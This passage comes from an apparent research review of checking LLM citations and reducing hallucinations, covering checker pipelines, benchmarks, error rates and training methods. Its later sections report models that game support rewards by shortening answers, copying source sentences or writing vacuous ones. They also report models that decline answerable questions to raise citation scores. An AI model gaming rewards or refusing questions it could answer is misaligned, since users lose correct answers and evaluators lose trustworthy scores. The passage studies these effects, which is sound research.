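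Agreement can also come from an earlier mistake in the same answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was about 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first one in a run, and there were almost four times as many of these later claims as first ones. Chakrabarti attributes the lower entropy to the model continuing from the first fabrication with little uncertainty.

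However, the comparison covers only false claims. A detector has to separate false claims from true ones, so it could still work if true claims in the same positions also had lower scores. An AUC for the later claims would show how many of them a detector would miss.

### Wrong sources and misdescribed sources

Sampling also fails when the model repeats a false source. Ten answers based on Thomas Germain's blog post would probably all name him as the hot-dog-eating champion. Even without a search, if the training text often repeats the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, a model may repeat it every time. Agrawal and colleagues call such a statement "grounded" because it comes from the training data, and their method does not try to detect it.

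Misdescriptions of real sources are even harder to catch. The model that misdescribed the SimpleQA paper in the HalluHard tests, for example, might still name the paper's authors correctly every time. Asking it what the paper covers would expose the error only if its answers varied. On HalluHard's research questions, GPT-5.2 with search misdescribed real sources far more often than it gave faulty references, so checking whether a reference exists would miss most of its failures there.

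Probes for invented names and dates can similarly miss a false connection between real things. For example, a sentence that cites *Miranda v. Arizona* for the right to same-sex marriage names a real case and a real right, but the case did not establish that right. Obeso and colleagues list such errors as a main limitation because there is no single invented item to flag. Their labelling process sometimes marked a whole phrase instead, so the probes may catch some of these errors, but not reliably.

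A second model working from memory can't settle whether an answer contains a hallucination either. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, used GPT-4.1 without web access to judge other models' answers. One answer said that *The Wall Street Journal* reports that the Golden State Warriors, a basketball team, play only in California. GPT-4.1 accepted it because the team plays its home games there. The team also plays in other states, and the newspaper had published no such article. Mao and colleagues had instructed GPT-4.1 to assess the claim when it couldn't confirm the citation, so even a correct verdict on the claim would have left the false attribution unchecked.

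## How is a claim checked against a source, and how reliable is the check?

A person or a program has to read a source to find out whether it supports a claim. Researchers now mostly use programs. The program splits an answer into separate claims, finds each cited source and confirms that it exists, picks out the relevant passages, judges whether they entail the claim, and combines the verdicts into a score. A mistake at any step can lead it to accept a bad citation or reject a good one.

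### From an answer to separate claims

Suppose an answer about George Harrison contains the sentence "He was 25 when it came out, and critics loved it." The checker splits the sentence into two claims and replaces the pronouns with what they refer to, so that each claim can be understood on its own: "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out" and "Critics loved *Wonderwall Music*".

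Splitting a text into parts and checking each one helps most when the text is long and has one wrong detail. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a checker that their company sells. It asks several language models questions about each part of a claim and combines the answers using fixed rules. One set of news summaries included 57 that the source articles did not fully support. The checker caught 33 of these, while one of its component models caught 21 when it checked each summary as a whole.

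However, each extra part adds another chance of a false alarm. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true parts and its errors are independent, it will reject about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴) of sentences with four true parts. Hobbs and Hinson's checker accepted only 71% of supported claims from Wikipedia, while the same component model accepted 88%. A sample of the errors suggests that the checker was too strict about fair paraphrases and trivial missing details.

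Judges also disagree when a claim's context is poorly restored. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a language model judged whether citations in research reports fully supported their claims, and agreed on 69% of the claims. Agreement rose to 75% when the study left out one system, whose claims were often hard to interpret.

### Finding the source and confirming that it exists

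A checker can open a web link directly, but it may have to search for a scholarly reference. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, tested such searches with 104 deliberately vague references, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the wrong paper in 15% to 19% of cases, whether it searched the web or a computer-science bibliography. A checker that opens the wrong paper will probably reject a good citation.

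A search can fail to find a work that exists, because databases are incomplete. Partly for this reason, an automated check in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) matched human labels on only 46% of a sample. A language model with web search then re-examined the 31,980 citations that the automated check had labeled fabricated or unverifiable.

Checkers also need a rule for references that are partly wrong. The same study counts a real paper with the wrong year as real, but a real title with another paper's authors as fabricated. Different versions of the same work often cause errors. Rao and Callison-Burch had a person re-grade 521 reference details that a language model had graded, and the two agreed on 80%. The model often marked a detail as wrong when it came from another version of the same work, while the person marked it as partly right.

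*CiteAudit* presents a benchmark and a system for detecting fabricated references. The system extracts each reference's title, authors and other details from a PDF and compares them with references it has already verified. If the similarity score is above 0.92, it accepts the reference immediately. Otherwise it searches the web and then, if necessary, scholarly databases, and a language model judges whether the details match. Accepting a reference based on similarity alone seems risky, because a reference with one changed author could be very similar to the real one.

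The benchmark has two test sets. The *generated* set contains 3,586 real references and 2,500 fakes, which the researchers made by altering details of real ones. The *real-world* set contains 2,889 correct and 467 faulty references from manuscripts and other scholarly records. The table gives the share of fakes each checker caught and the share of real references it wrongly flagged.

| Checker | Generated: fakes caught | Generated: real ones flagged | Real-world: fakes caught | Real-world: real ones flagged |
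|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's system | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.2 rejected no correct references in the generated set but almost half of those in the real-world set. Messier formatting in the real-world set may explain part of the increase, although Claude rejected a much smaller share of correct references there than in the generated set. The general-purpose models also did not reliably search when told to, so they may have judged some references from memory.

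*CiteAudit* argues that its generated fakes resemble natural ones because GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 72.4% of both. But this comparison leaves out real references, on which GPTZero's false alarms rose from 17% to 47%. The generated set is therefore a poor guide to how often a checker will reject good references. A later benchmark, *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), includes 807 references from submissions that conference organisers had rejected for containing fabricated references. It sorts references into three classes, rather than just real or fake, and grades each detail.

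### Choosing passages and judging entailment

After finding the source, the checker must decide how much of it to give the judge. An *entailment model* is a small language model that takes a passage and a claim and estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim. These models work best on short passages, so a checker may split a long document into overlapping windows, score each one and keep the highest score. Chaganti used this method to score the research briefs written on a laptop.

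The method can fail when the evidence is spread across windows. If one window gives Harrison's date of birth and another gives the album's release date, neither window entails that he was 25 when the album came out, although the whole document does. The same thing happens when a claim rests on two sources and the checker reads them separately. *Verify with Caution* (2025), a study of automatic checkers, covers only claims checked against a single document, so its results don't show how well checkers combine sources.

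A judge that sees only a snippet instead of the full text can miss evidence further down the page, or accept a claim that the rest of the page qualifies. For example, a snippet might include the sentence reporting that a drug cut deaths by 30% but omit the next one, which limits the result to patients over 65. Even a judge that selects passages from the full text, such as HalluHard's, could miss that limit.

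*AttributionBench* (2024) tested how well language models judge whether sources support claims. Onweller and colleagues report that a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached only about 80% on a score that weights supported and unsupported claims equally. *Verify with Caution* notes that a major source of error was a difference between the information the human annotators saw and the information the automatic checkers saw. In such a test, a checker can be marked wrong even when its verdict is right for the text it received.

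The last step is to turn a probability into a verdict. Chaganti counted a claim as supported if the probability was at least 0.5. For briefs based on search results, with 1,500 characters shown per source, this gave a support rate of 58%. The rate would have been 67% with a threshold of 0.3 and 49% with a threshold of 0.7.

Chaganti also scored all 9,226 claims with a second entailment model. The two models' overall support rates were almost the same, at 51% and 52%, but they disagreed on a quarter of the individual claims.

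### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that automatically measures citation recall and precision. ALCE checks whole sentences rather than atomic claims. Let *C* be the set of passages cited for a sentence *s*, and let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if an entailment model classifies the text *P* as entailing *s*, and 0 otherwise.

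- The recall of a sentence is 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, where the model reads all the cited passages together. Otherwise it is 0.
- The precision of a citation *c* is 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0. A citation is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1, meaning that it does not support the sentence alone and the other citations support it without help.

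Citation recall is the average over sentences, and citation precision is the average over citations. Suppose passage 1 gives Harrison's date of birth, passage 2 gives the release date of *Wonderwall Music*, and passage 3 describes his childhood home. A model writes a three-sentence answer:

| Sentence | Passages cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
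| Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Critics praised *Wonderwall Music*. | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three sentences have full support, so recall is 67%. Three of the five citations count as good, so precision is 60%. In the middle sentence, passages 1 and 2 are both needed to work out the age. Passage 3 is irrelevant because the other two support the sentence without it. If the model had left the last sentence uncited, recall would still be 67%, but precision would rise to 3/4, or 75%.

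The formulas do not handle partial support well. Suppose the model also cited a fourth passage for Harrison's age, one that gave both dates. Passage 1 would then count as "irrelevant", because it does not establish the age by itself and the other passages now establish it without passage 1. Human annotators could answer "partially supports", so they would still give it credit. Partly for this reason, ALCE's judgments matched human judgments 85.1% of the time for recall but only 77.6% of the time for precision.

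Gao and colleagues also found that a score becomes less reliable when a system uses it to choose answers. They had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest ALCE recall. On one question set, this raised ALCE's recall score by 8.6 points, from 75.3% to 83.9%, but recall as judged by people rose by only 4.6 points, from 74.7% to 79.3%.

Unlike ALCE's citation scores, FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures whether the claims in a text are true. It splits the text into atomic claims and calculates the percentage that outside evidence supports. The original version checked biographies against Wikipedia and ignored any citations in the text. SAFE, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, uses web search instead of a fixed collection. A language model rewrites each claim so that it stands on its own, searches Google for evidence and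 judges whether the results support the claim. Citation scores and factual accuracy scores can complement each other, and *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) reports both for answers to experts' questions.

A claim that same-sex couples have a right to marry, cited to *Miranda v. Arizona*, would fail ALCE but should pass FActScore and SAFE, since the right exists. Thomas Germain invented a hot-dog-eating victory in a blog post. A claim that he won would pass ALCE if the answer cited the post. It would probably fail FActScore because Wikipedia doesn't support it, but it might pass SAFE if the search returned the post.

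### Small checkers and large judges

An entailment model can be much smaller than the model whose answers it checks. *MiniCheck* (2024) trained small models on artificial examples of factual errors, generated partly with GPT-4. The best had 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost. The paper also introduced LLM-AggreFact, which now combines human-labelled claims from 11 datasets.

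LLM-AggreFact measures *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. By mid-November 2026, the top five systems on its public leaderboard were all *decision models*, which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. They scored between 78.5% and 79.5%, and a smaller decision model with 9 billion parameters scored 77.8%. Hobbs and Hinson's checker scored 79.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the best of them.

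Hobbs and Hinson also compared their checker with its three component models on 2,992 of the claims. They did not name the models.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General-purpose frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

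Decision model A and the frontier model have almost the same balanced accuracy, but model A misses about a third of the unsupported claims and the frontier model misses a fifth. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) found a similar trade-off on 495 claims. Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, scored 73.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8%, but Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 28. Checking 1,000 claims cost about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra.

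Jev scores 78.7% on the leaderboard, more than five points higher than in Do Rosario and Atef's test. They used their own instructions and a small sample from a different part of the benchmark, so scores from separate tests are not closely comparable.

MiniCheck may no longer be competitive. *PremiseCheck* (2026) uses Jev to check statements in peer reviews against the paper under review. Replacing Jev with a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model lowered the score from 63.0 to 54.0. MiniCheck scored 59.5 when it checked each comment whole, which is further evidence that splitting doesn't always help. However, peer reviews differ from the text MiniCheck was built for, and MiniCheck was given shortened papers.

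A small checker can do better if it reasons before giving a verdict. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports a gain of 20.6 points over a version of the same model that did not reason first. GPT-6 Astra gained only 0.3 points when Do Rosario and Atef raised its reasoning effort, but they had instructed it not to reason in its output.

A more expensive model doesn't necessarily check citations better. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with planted errors. In one pair, the claim called the Taylor series a finite sum, but the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. The models' costs differed by a factor of up to 49, but they found no statistically significant difference in how well the models judged whether a source supported a claim.

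The judges rejected about 86% of even the subtlest planted errors. They more often erred by rejecting good citations, at rates from 18% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. These rates are imprecise because only about 115 of the citations supported their claims. All the claim-citation pairs came from a single artificial report, and two of the eight judges had helped produce the labels before a person reviewed them.

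### Disagreement about partial support

Judges are sometimes too lenient. In 85% of the disagreements over full support in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the model accepted a claim and the researchers did not. The researchers were told to accept a claim only if the sources supported every aspect of it. A judge may also look stricter on reports with planted errors than it would on ordinary reports. Correcting a judge's results on the assumption that it is always too strict, or always too lenient, could therefore make them worse.

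*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on answers from 45 entries to a research competition. GPT-4o and the judges gave the same label 56% of the time when the judges started from scratch and 72% when the judges edited labels already provided. Some of this increase may have occurred because people tend to leave an existing label alone. Most disagreements were over sentences with partial support.

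When another person and a different language model reviewed the disagreements between GPT-4o and the original human judges, both sided with GPT-4o more often. The original judges had sometimes read the passages carelessly. Splitting sentences into atomic claims can remove some cases of partial support, but not all. For example, if a review calls an album "mostly enjoyable", readers may still disagree about whether it supports "critics loved it".

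More detailed labels may make checks more reliable. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) treats partial support as a separate category. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research, has separate labels for whether a source exists, whether the report represents it accurately and whether it applies. Its automated judge agreed closely with a legal expert, with a kappa of 0.82 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study doesn't show whether the labels or the precise wording of legal sources made agreement easier.

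Errors in the labels also limit how well a checker can score. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found ambiguous and mislabelled examples in standard benchmarks, including two of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Some of the 20 points between the best checkers and a perfect score are therefore probably due to flawed examples, and a one-point gap between two checkers is little evidence that one is better.

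### Errors in a check of 1,000 claims

Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. A checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. It therefore flags 170 claims, 80 correctly (47%) and 90 wrongly. Deleting every flagged claim would reduce the unsupported share from 10% to 2.4% (20 of the remaining 830), but it would also remove 90 supported claims.

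This checker's balanced accuracy is 85%, which is higher than that of any system on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. A checker with the same rates as the frontier model in Hobbs and Hinson's table would also catch about 80 of the unsupported claims, but it would wrongly flag 183 supported ones. A checker with decision model A's rates would wrongly flag about 95 supported claims and miss 32 unsupported ones.

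A flag is more likely to be wrong when errors are rarer. If 2% of the claims were unsupported, the checker in the example would flag 16 unsupported claims and 98 supported ones, so only 14% of its flags would be right. The problem is worse for hallucinated references in published papers, which are rarer still. If 0.39% of 100,000 arXiv references were hallucinated, the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated, a checker with the real-world error rates of *CiteAudit*'s system would flag about 370 of the hallucinated references and 5,100 of the others.

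A checker's flags can also give a misleading estimate of how common errors are. In the 1,000-claim example, it flags 17% of the claims when only 10% are unsupported. If *q* is the share flagged, *r* the share of unsupported claims caught and *f* the share of supported claims wrongly flagged, the true share is

(*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*) = (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

This correction works only if *r* and *f* come from human-labelled claims similar to those being checked. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same cited answers about scientific papers. The checkers flagged from about 3% to about 18% of the citations as unsupported. In pairwise comparisons of three of the checkers, only 27% to 30% of the flags were on the same citations.

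Goo and colleagues also measured the checkers' error rates on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages. The most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported claims and rejected 54% of the unsupported ones, while the strictest accepted only 25% and rejected 97%. Yet no checker flagged more than about 18% of the citations in the cited answers. The strictest checker must therefore have rejected a much smaller share of good citations there, so using its error rates from the labelled pairs to correct its results on the cited answers would give wrong figures.

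The three checkers that produced continuous scores were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones. Much of the difference in their verdicts therefore came from where each drew the line. Goo and colleagues propose setting that line with human-labelled examples. The method takes the checker's scores for *n* citations known to be unsupported and sorts them from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share α of unsupported citations, it uses the score in position *k* as the threshold, where

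*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. Flagging every citation that scores no higher than the 90th example gives at least a 90% chance of catching a new unsupported citation, as long as it comes from the same kind of material as the examples. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, so a poor checker could meet it by flagging almost everything. And if the new errors are subtler than those in the examples, the checker may miss more than 10% of them.

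## Do attribution checks reduce hallucinated content?

Attribution checks can greatly reduce unsupported claims and broken references. There is less evidence that they make answers more accurate, because most tests measure whether a source exists or supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Developers can use these checks during training, while a model writes, or after it finishes an answer. In each case, a system can also improve its score by answering fewer questions, writing less or copying its sources.

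### Instructions, selected passages and exact quotations

The simplest method is to ask the model for sources. Zhao and colleagues' survey of attribution techniques describes QUIP, which prompts a model to attribute its claims explicitly, and RECITE, which has it write out relevant information before answering. A model can follow either instruction from memory, so the source or the recited passage may itself be hallucinated.

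Supplying documents in a prompt can have erratic effects. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, gave models five documents with each question, plus two examples of well-cited answers. In ASQA, one set of factual questions, the documents contained at least part of the answer 64% of the time. Llama 3 8B answered only 1.5% of these questions and scored 86.5 out of 100 for its citations, while Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 98.5% and scored 6.7. Llama's high citation score is weak evidence of its usefulness, since it declined almost every question. Stronger models seem to respond better to instructions. In Hirsch and colleagues' tests, one added instruction modestly improved AI-Q's citations.

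Another approach is to choose the evidence before writing. Aviv Slobodkin and colleagues proposed this in *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024). Their system marks the parts of the documents it will use, groups them by planned sentence, and writes each sentence from its group. To write that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, it would first mark his date of birth and the album's release date. Those two phrases become the citation, so a reader does not have to search two whole documents.

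Slobodkin and colleagues tested the method on summaries of several documents and on long answers to questions. The citations were more concise than those from other methods and supported the text at least as well, and people needed less time to check it. These tests measured whether the sources supported the text, not whether the text was true. An answer can also match its citation but be misleading if the selection leaves out a sentence that limits a finding to certain patients.

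Some systems shorten the documents instead. PRCA condenses the supporting sentences, and RECOMP tailors its summary of each document to the question. This gives the model less text to mix up, but the summaries are also machine-written and can contain mistakes, as AI-Q's did.

Software can also prevent a model from changing the words it quotes. In January 2025 Anthropic added a feature called Citations to its developer interface. It splits a supplied document into sentences, and Claude indicates which sentences each part of its answer relies on. The software then copies those sentences from the document, so Claude can't add words to a quotation, as Gemini did to one from Radio France. The feature guarantees that the quoted passage exists, but not that it supports the claim.

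Szeider used the same principle for scholarly references. A model searched DBLP, a computer-science bibliography, and gave a program the identifier of the paper it chose. The program saved DBLP's record directly to a file, so the model could not rewrite it. The table compares this method with two others on the 104 deliberately vague references, with results averaged over three runs.

| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes the reference | DBLP, program saves the record |
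|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Right paper, details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Access to DBLP eliminated wrong details, such as changing the author "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad". Saving the record directly also eliminated missing details. But whenever the model chose the right paper, the saved record was bound to match the correct answer, which also came from DBLP. The method did not help the model choose the right paper, and a complete, accurate reference to the wrong paper may be harder to notice than a garbled one.

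### Training models to support their claims

DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) was an early model trained to give evidence for its answers. The 280-billion-parameter model answered each question with a short claim and a word-for-word quotation from a web page. DeepMind trained it to produce the kinds of answers that people preferred in comparisons. Human raters judged its answers plausible and supported for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set of questions that called for an explanation. When it declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure of, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. A false claim could still pass if it sounded plausible and an unreliable page supported it.

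Song and colleagues developed Trust-Align, a method that trains models to cite well and to decline when the documents don't contain an answer. They built about 19,000 pairs of responses. The preferred response in each pair covers the known answer with correct citations, or declines if the documents don't support any part of that answer. The other response contains a mistake, such as a bad citation, an unnecessary refusal or an answer without evidence. Training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred response.

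The table compares Llama 3 8B trained with Trust-Align to the same model trained with Front, an earlier citation training method that doesn't teach refusal. The citation score combines recall and precision. The correctness score counts only facts that appear in the documents. Both scores are out of 100.

| | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents contain an answer | 64.3% | 29.5% | 20.7% |
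| Questions answered, Front | 99.1% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Questions answered, Trust-Align | 56.4% | 22.4% | 15.5% |
| Citation score, Front | 66.1 | 20.4 | 44.7 |
| Citation score, Trust-Align | 88.3 | 58.8 | 50.2 |
| Correctness, Front | 62.3 | 13.5 | 19.0 |
| Correctness, Trust-Align | 53.9 | 35.4 | 20.8 |

Citations improved on all three sets, but correctness fell on ASQA. The documents contained answers to more questions than the model answered, so it must have declined at least 8% of the ASQA questions unnecessarily. The loss can be larger on unfamiliar questions. On ExpertQA, which was not part of the training data, Llama 3.2 3B answered only 7% of questions after Trust-Align, compared with 83% after Front. Its citation score rose from 50.9 to 78.4, while correctness fell from 27.2 to 11.7.

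Learning to decline accounts for only part of the improvement in citations. When Song and colleagues removed all the unanswerable questions from the training data, Llama 3 8B answered every ASQA question and still had a citation score of 81.4. Trust-Align also defines a justified refusal by whether the documents contain the answer, not by whether the model can answer without them. If none of the documents named the capital of Germany, the model would have to decline even though it could correctly answer "Berlin".

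*C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) changes how a model represents the citation itself. In most models, a marker such as "[2]" is a generic symbol only weakly connected to the second document. C2-Cite represents the marker by the average of the numbers that stand for the words in that document. When a built-in classifier detects that the next token should be a citation, the model compares its current internal state with each document's average and picks the closest match. It can therefore cite only documents in its input.

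On the three question sets in the ALCE benchmark, C2-Cite's citation quality was on average 5.8% higher than Front's, and its answers were 17.4% more correct when checked against reference answers. The gain in correctness is some evidence that training a model to cite can also make it more accurate. But C2-Cite uses an average over each whole document, which probably captures the document's subject better than it captures any single fact, so the method may have trouble choosing between two documents on the same subject.

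### Shorter answers and copied sentences

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for supported claims, but the model can also earn that reward by making fewer claims. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *From Refuse to Richness*. Their simplest reward gives an answer 1 point if every sentence is supported by a supplied document or reliable general knowledge, and 0 otherwise. They compared it with a reward for covering the points on a checklist written for each question. If an answer misses any required points, its coverage score is 0.8 times the share of required points it includes, so an answer with three out of four scores 0.6. Optional points count only once all the required ones are included.

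The combined reward in the table gives 50% of its weight to support, 40% to coverage and 10% to whether a judge prefers the answer over one from the untrained model.

| Model | Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Support | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Coverage | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
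| Qwen3-4B | Combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | None | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Support | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Coverage | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Combined | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

Shorter answers could explain much of the gain from the support reward. Suppose each sentence has the same chance *p* of being supported, independently of the others. An answer with *n* sentences is then fully supported with probability *p*ⁿ. The untrained DeepSeek model's answers averaged 19.4 sentences and 20.6% were fully supported, so *p* is about 0.92. If *p* stayed the same and the answers shrank to 8.6 sentences, about 50% would be fully supported, close to the trained model's 51.2%. For Qwen, the same calculation gives 32%, and a rise to that level would account for a little over half of its improvement.

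This is only a rough estimate, because sentences in an answer are not independent and the figures are averages over four tests. But it agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the share of supported claims changed much less during Qwen's training than the other measures did. In one of the four tests, the models wrote biographies from memory. Almost all of these contained errors, whichever reward was used, so the training did not make up for missing knowledge.

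Models also tended to write shorter long-form answers in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which checked their claims against supplied text or search results during training.

Copying is another way to earn the reward. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models with a reward *R* equal to the share of an answer's sentences that the supplied passages support. Let *s*_c be the share of copied sentences with support, *s*_a the share of sentences in the model's own words with support, and ρ the share of sentences that are copied. Then

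*R* = *s*_a + ρ(*s*_c − *s*_a)

In one set of answers, human annotators found that 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the models' own sentences were unsupported. With those rates, a model that copied nothing would earn 0.878, and a model that copied half of its sentences would earn about 0.93, although its own sentences would be no more reliable. (A few copied sentences can count as unsupported because the test for copying allows some changes.)

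The table shows the results of training Qwen3.5-9B with this reward and testing it on ASQA. The last column is the percentage of known short answers that the model's responses contained.

| Training | Supported sentences | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Known answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
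| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Almost everything written by the model trained with the plain support reward was supported, but its responses contained far fewer of the right answers. Each penalty reduced copying and increased refusals. With the copying penalty, two-thirds of the sentences also contained so little information that the question alone supported them, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

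Pham and colleagues therefore changed the reward so that a sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, the question alone does not, and less than half of it is copied. They also scored each sentence separately, because a single score for the whole answer rewards its copied sentences along with its original ones. Across four models and five question sets, the unsupported share of the models' own sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the models wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. Human annotators checked one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that its share of unsupported sentences had fallen from 33.2% to 24.8%.

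This is the most convincing result of the training studies because support improved without shorter answers or more copying. Even so, accuracy on ASQA, measured as the share of known answers that the models included, changed by less than one percentage point. The models also became less likely to decline when the passages did not contain an answer, so Pham and colleagues suggest combining their reward with training on justified refusals. All of the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

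### Checking and revising a finished answer

A separate system can correct an answer after a model has written it, without retraining the model. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built an early system of this kind with Google's PaLM model. In one of their examples, the text to check said that people's noses switch between nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. RARR works as follows:

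1. PaLM writes questions that cover everything in the text that needs checking, such as "How often do your nostrils switch?" It does this three times, and RARR keeps all the different questions.
2. RARR searches Google for each question, takes five pages and divides them into overlapping passages of four sentences. A smaller model picks the most relevant passage for each question.
3. PaLM works out how the text and the passage would each answer the question. Here the text implies 45 minutes and the passage implies about two hours.
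4. If the answers disagree, PaLM identifies the words that need to change and rewrites them. RARR rejects an edit that changes more than 50 characters or half of the text.
5. After repeating steps 3 and 4 for every question, RARR selects up to five passages to present as evidence.

Human annotators judged how many sentences the selected evidence fully supported, before and after editing, and whether the edited text kept its original meaning. The table compares RARR with EFEC, an older editing model that used the same search results.

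| Text | Supported before | After RARR | After EFEC | Meaning kept by RARR | Meaning kept by EFEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | 35.4% | 43.4% | 48.3% | 90.0% | 16.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.5% | 31.5% | 51.7% | 92.6% | 6.0% |
| Replies in conversations | 13.2% | 28.3% | 48.7% | 95.6% | 39.7% |

EFEC achieved higher support partly by deleting much of the text. One passage named the judge who headed an Indian pay commission, gave the year the commission was created and dated its report to 2016. EFEC kept only the year of creation, while RARR kept all three details and corrected the report's date to 2015.

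After RARR's edits, more than half of the sentences in each set still lacked full support. One reason is that RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. Some of these claims need no evidence, but others are hallucinations. RARR can also fail to find support for facts that are too obvious for anyone to write down, such as "Video games require electricity."

Gao and colleagues also found that the edits made answers to factual questions about 5% more accurate but slightly reduced accuracy on reasoning questions. For one reasoning question, the original answer was that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged, even though it no longer followed.

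Misleading evidence can lead an attribution check to replace a correct claim with a false one. RARR changed the original network of the drama *In the Heat of the Night* from NBC to MeTV because it found a page inviting people to watch the show on MeTV, which airs reruns. Results also depend on the search query, because a search that repeats the claim is more likely to find pages that repeat it, whether or not it is true. When the claim was that California grows the most peaches, searching for that sentence turned up an article that supported it, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" turned up a newer article that named South Carolina.

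RARR is also expensive to run. Checking a text with eight questions takes eight searches, eight comparisons and up to eight edits, and a large model performs most of these steps. Training costs a developer much more at the start but adds no searches or checks to each answer.

Newer systems treat unsupported claims more strictly than RARR does. According to Zhao and colleagues, CaLM keeps only the parts of an answer it can verify, and AGREE searches again when it detects an unsupported statement. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes an agent that revises finished research reports. The agent looks for new evidence on each claim that matters to the conclusion, keeps supported claims, corrects contradicted ones, and qualifies or removes the rest. However, it searches the same collection as the agent that wrote the report, so it may find the same misleading pages.

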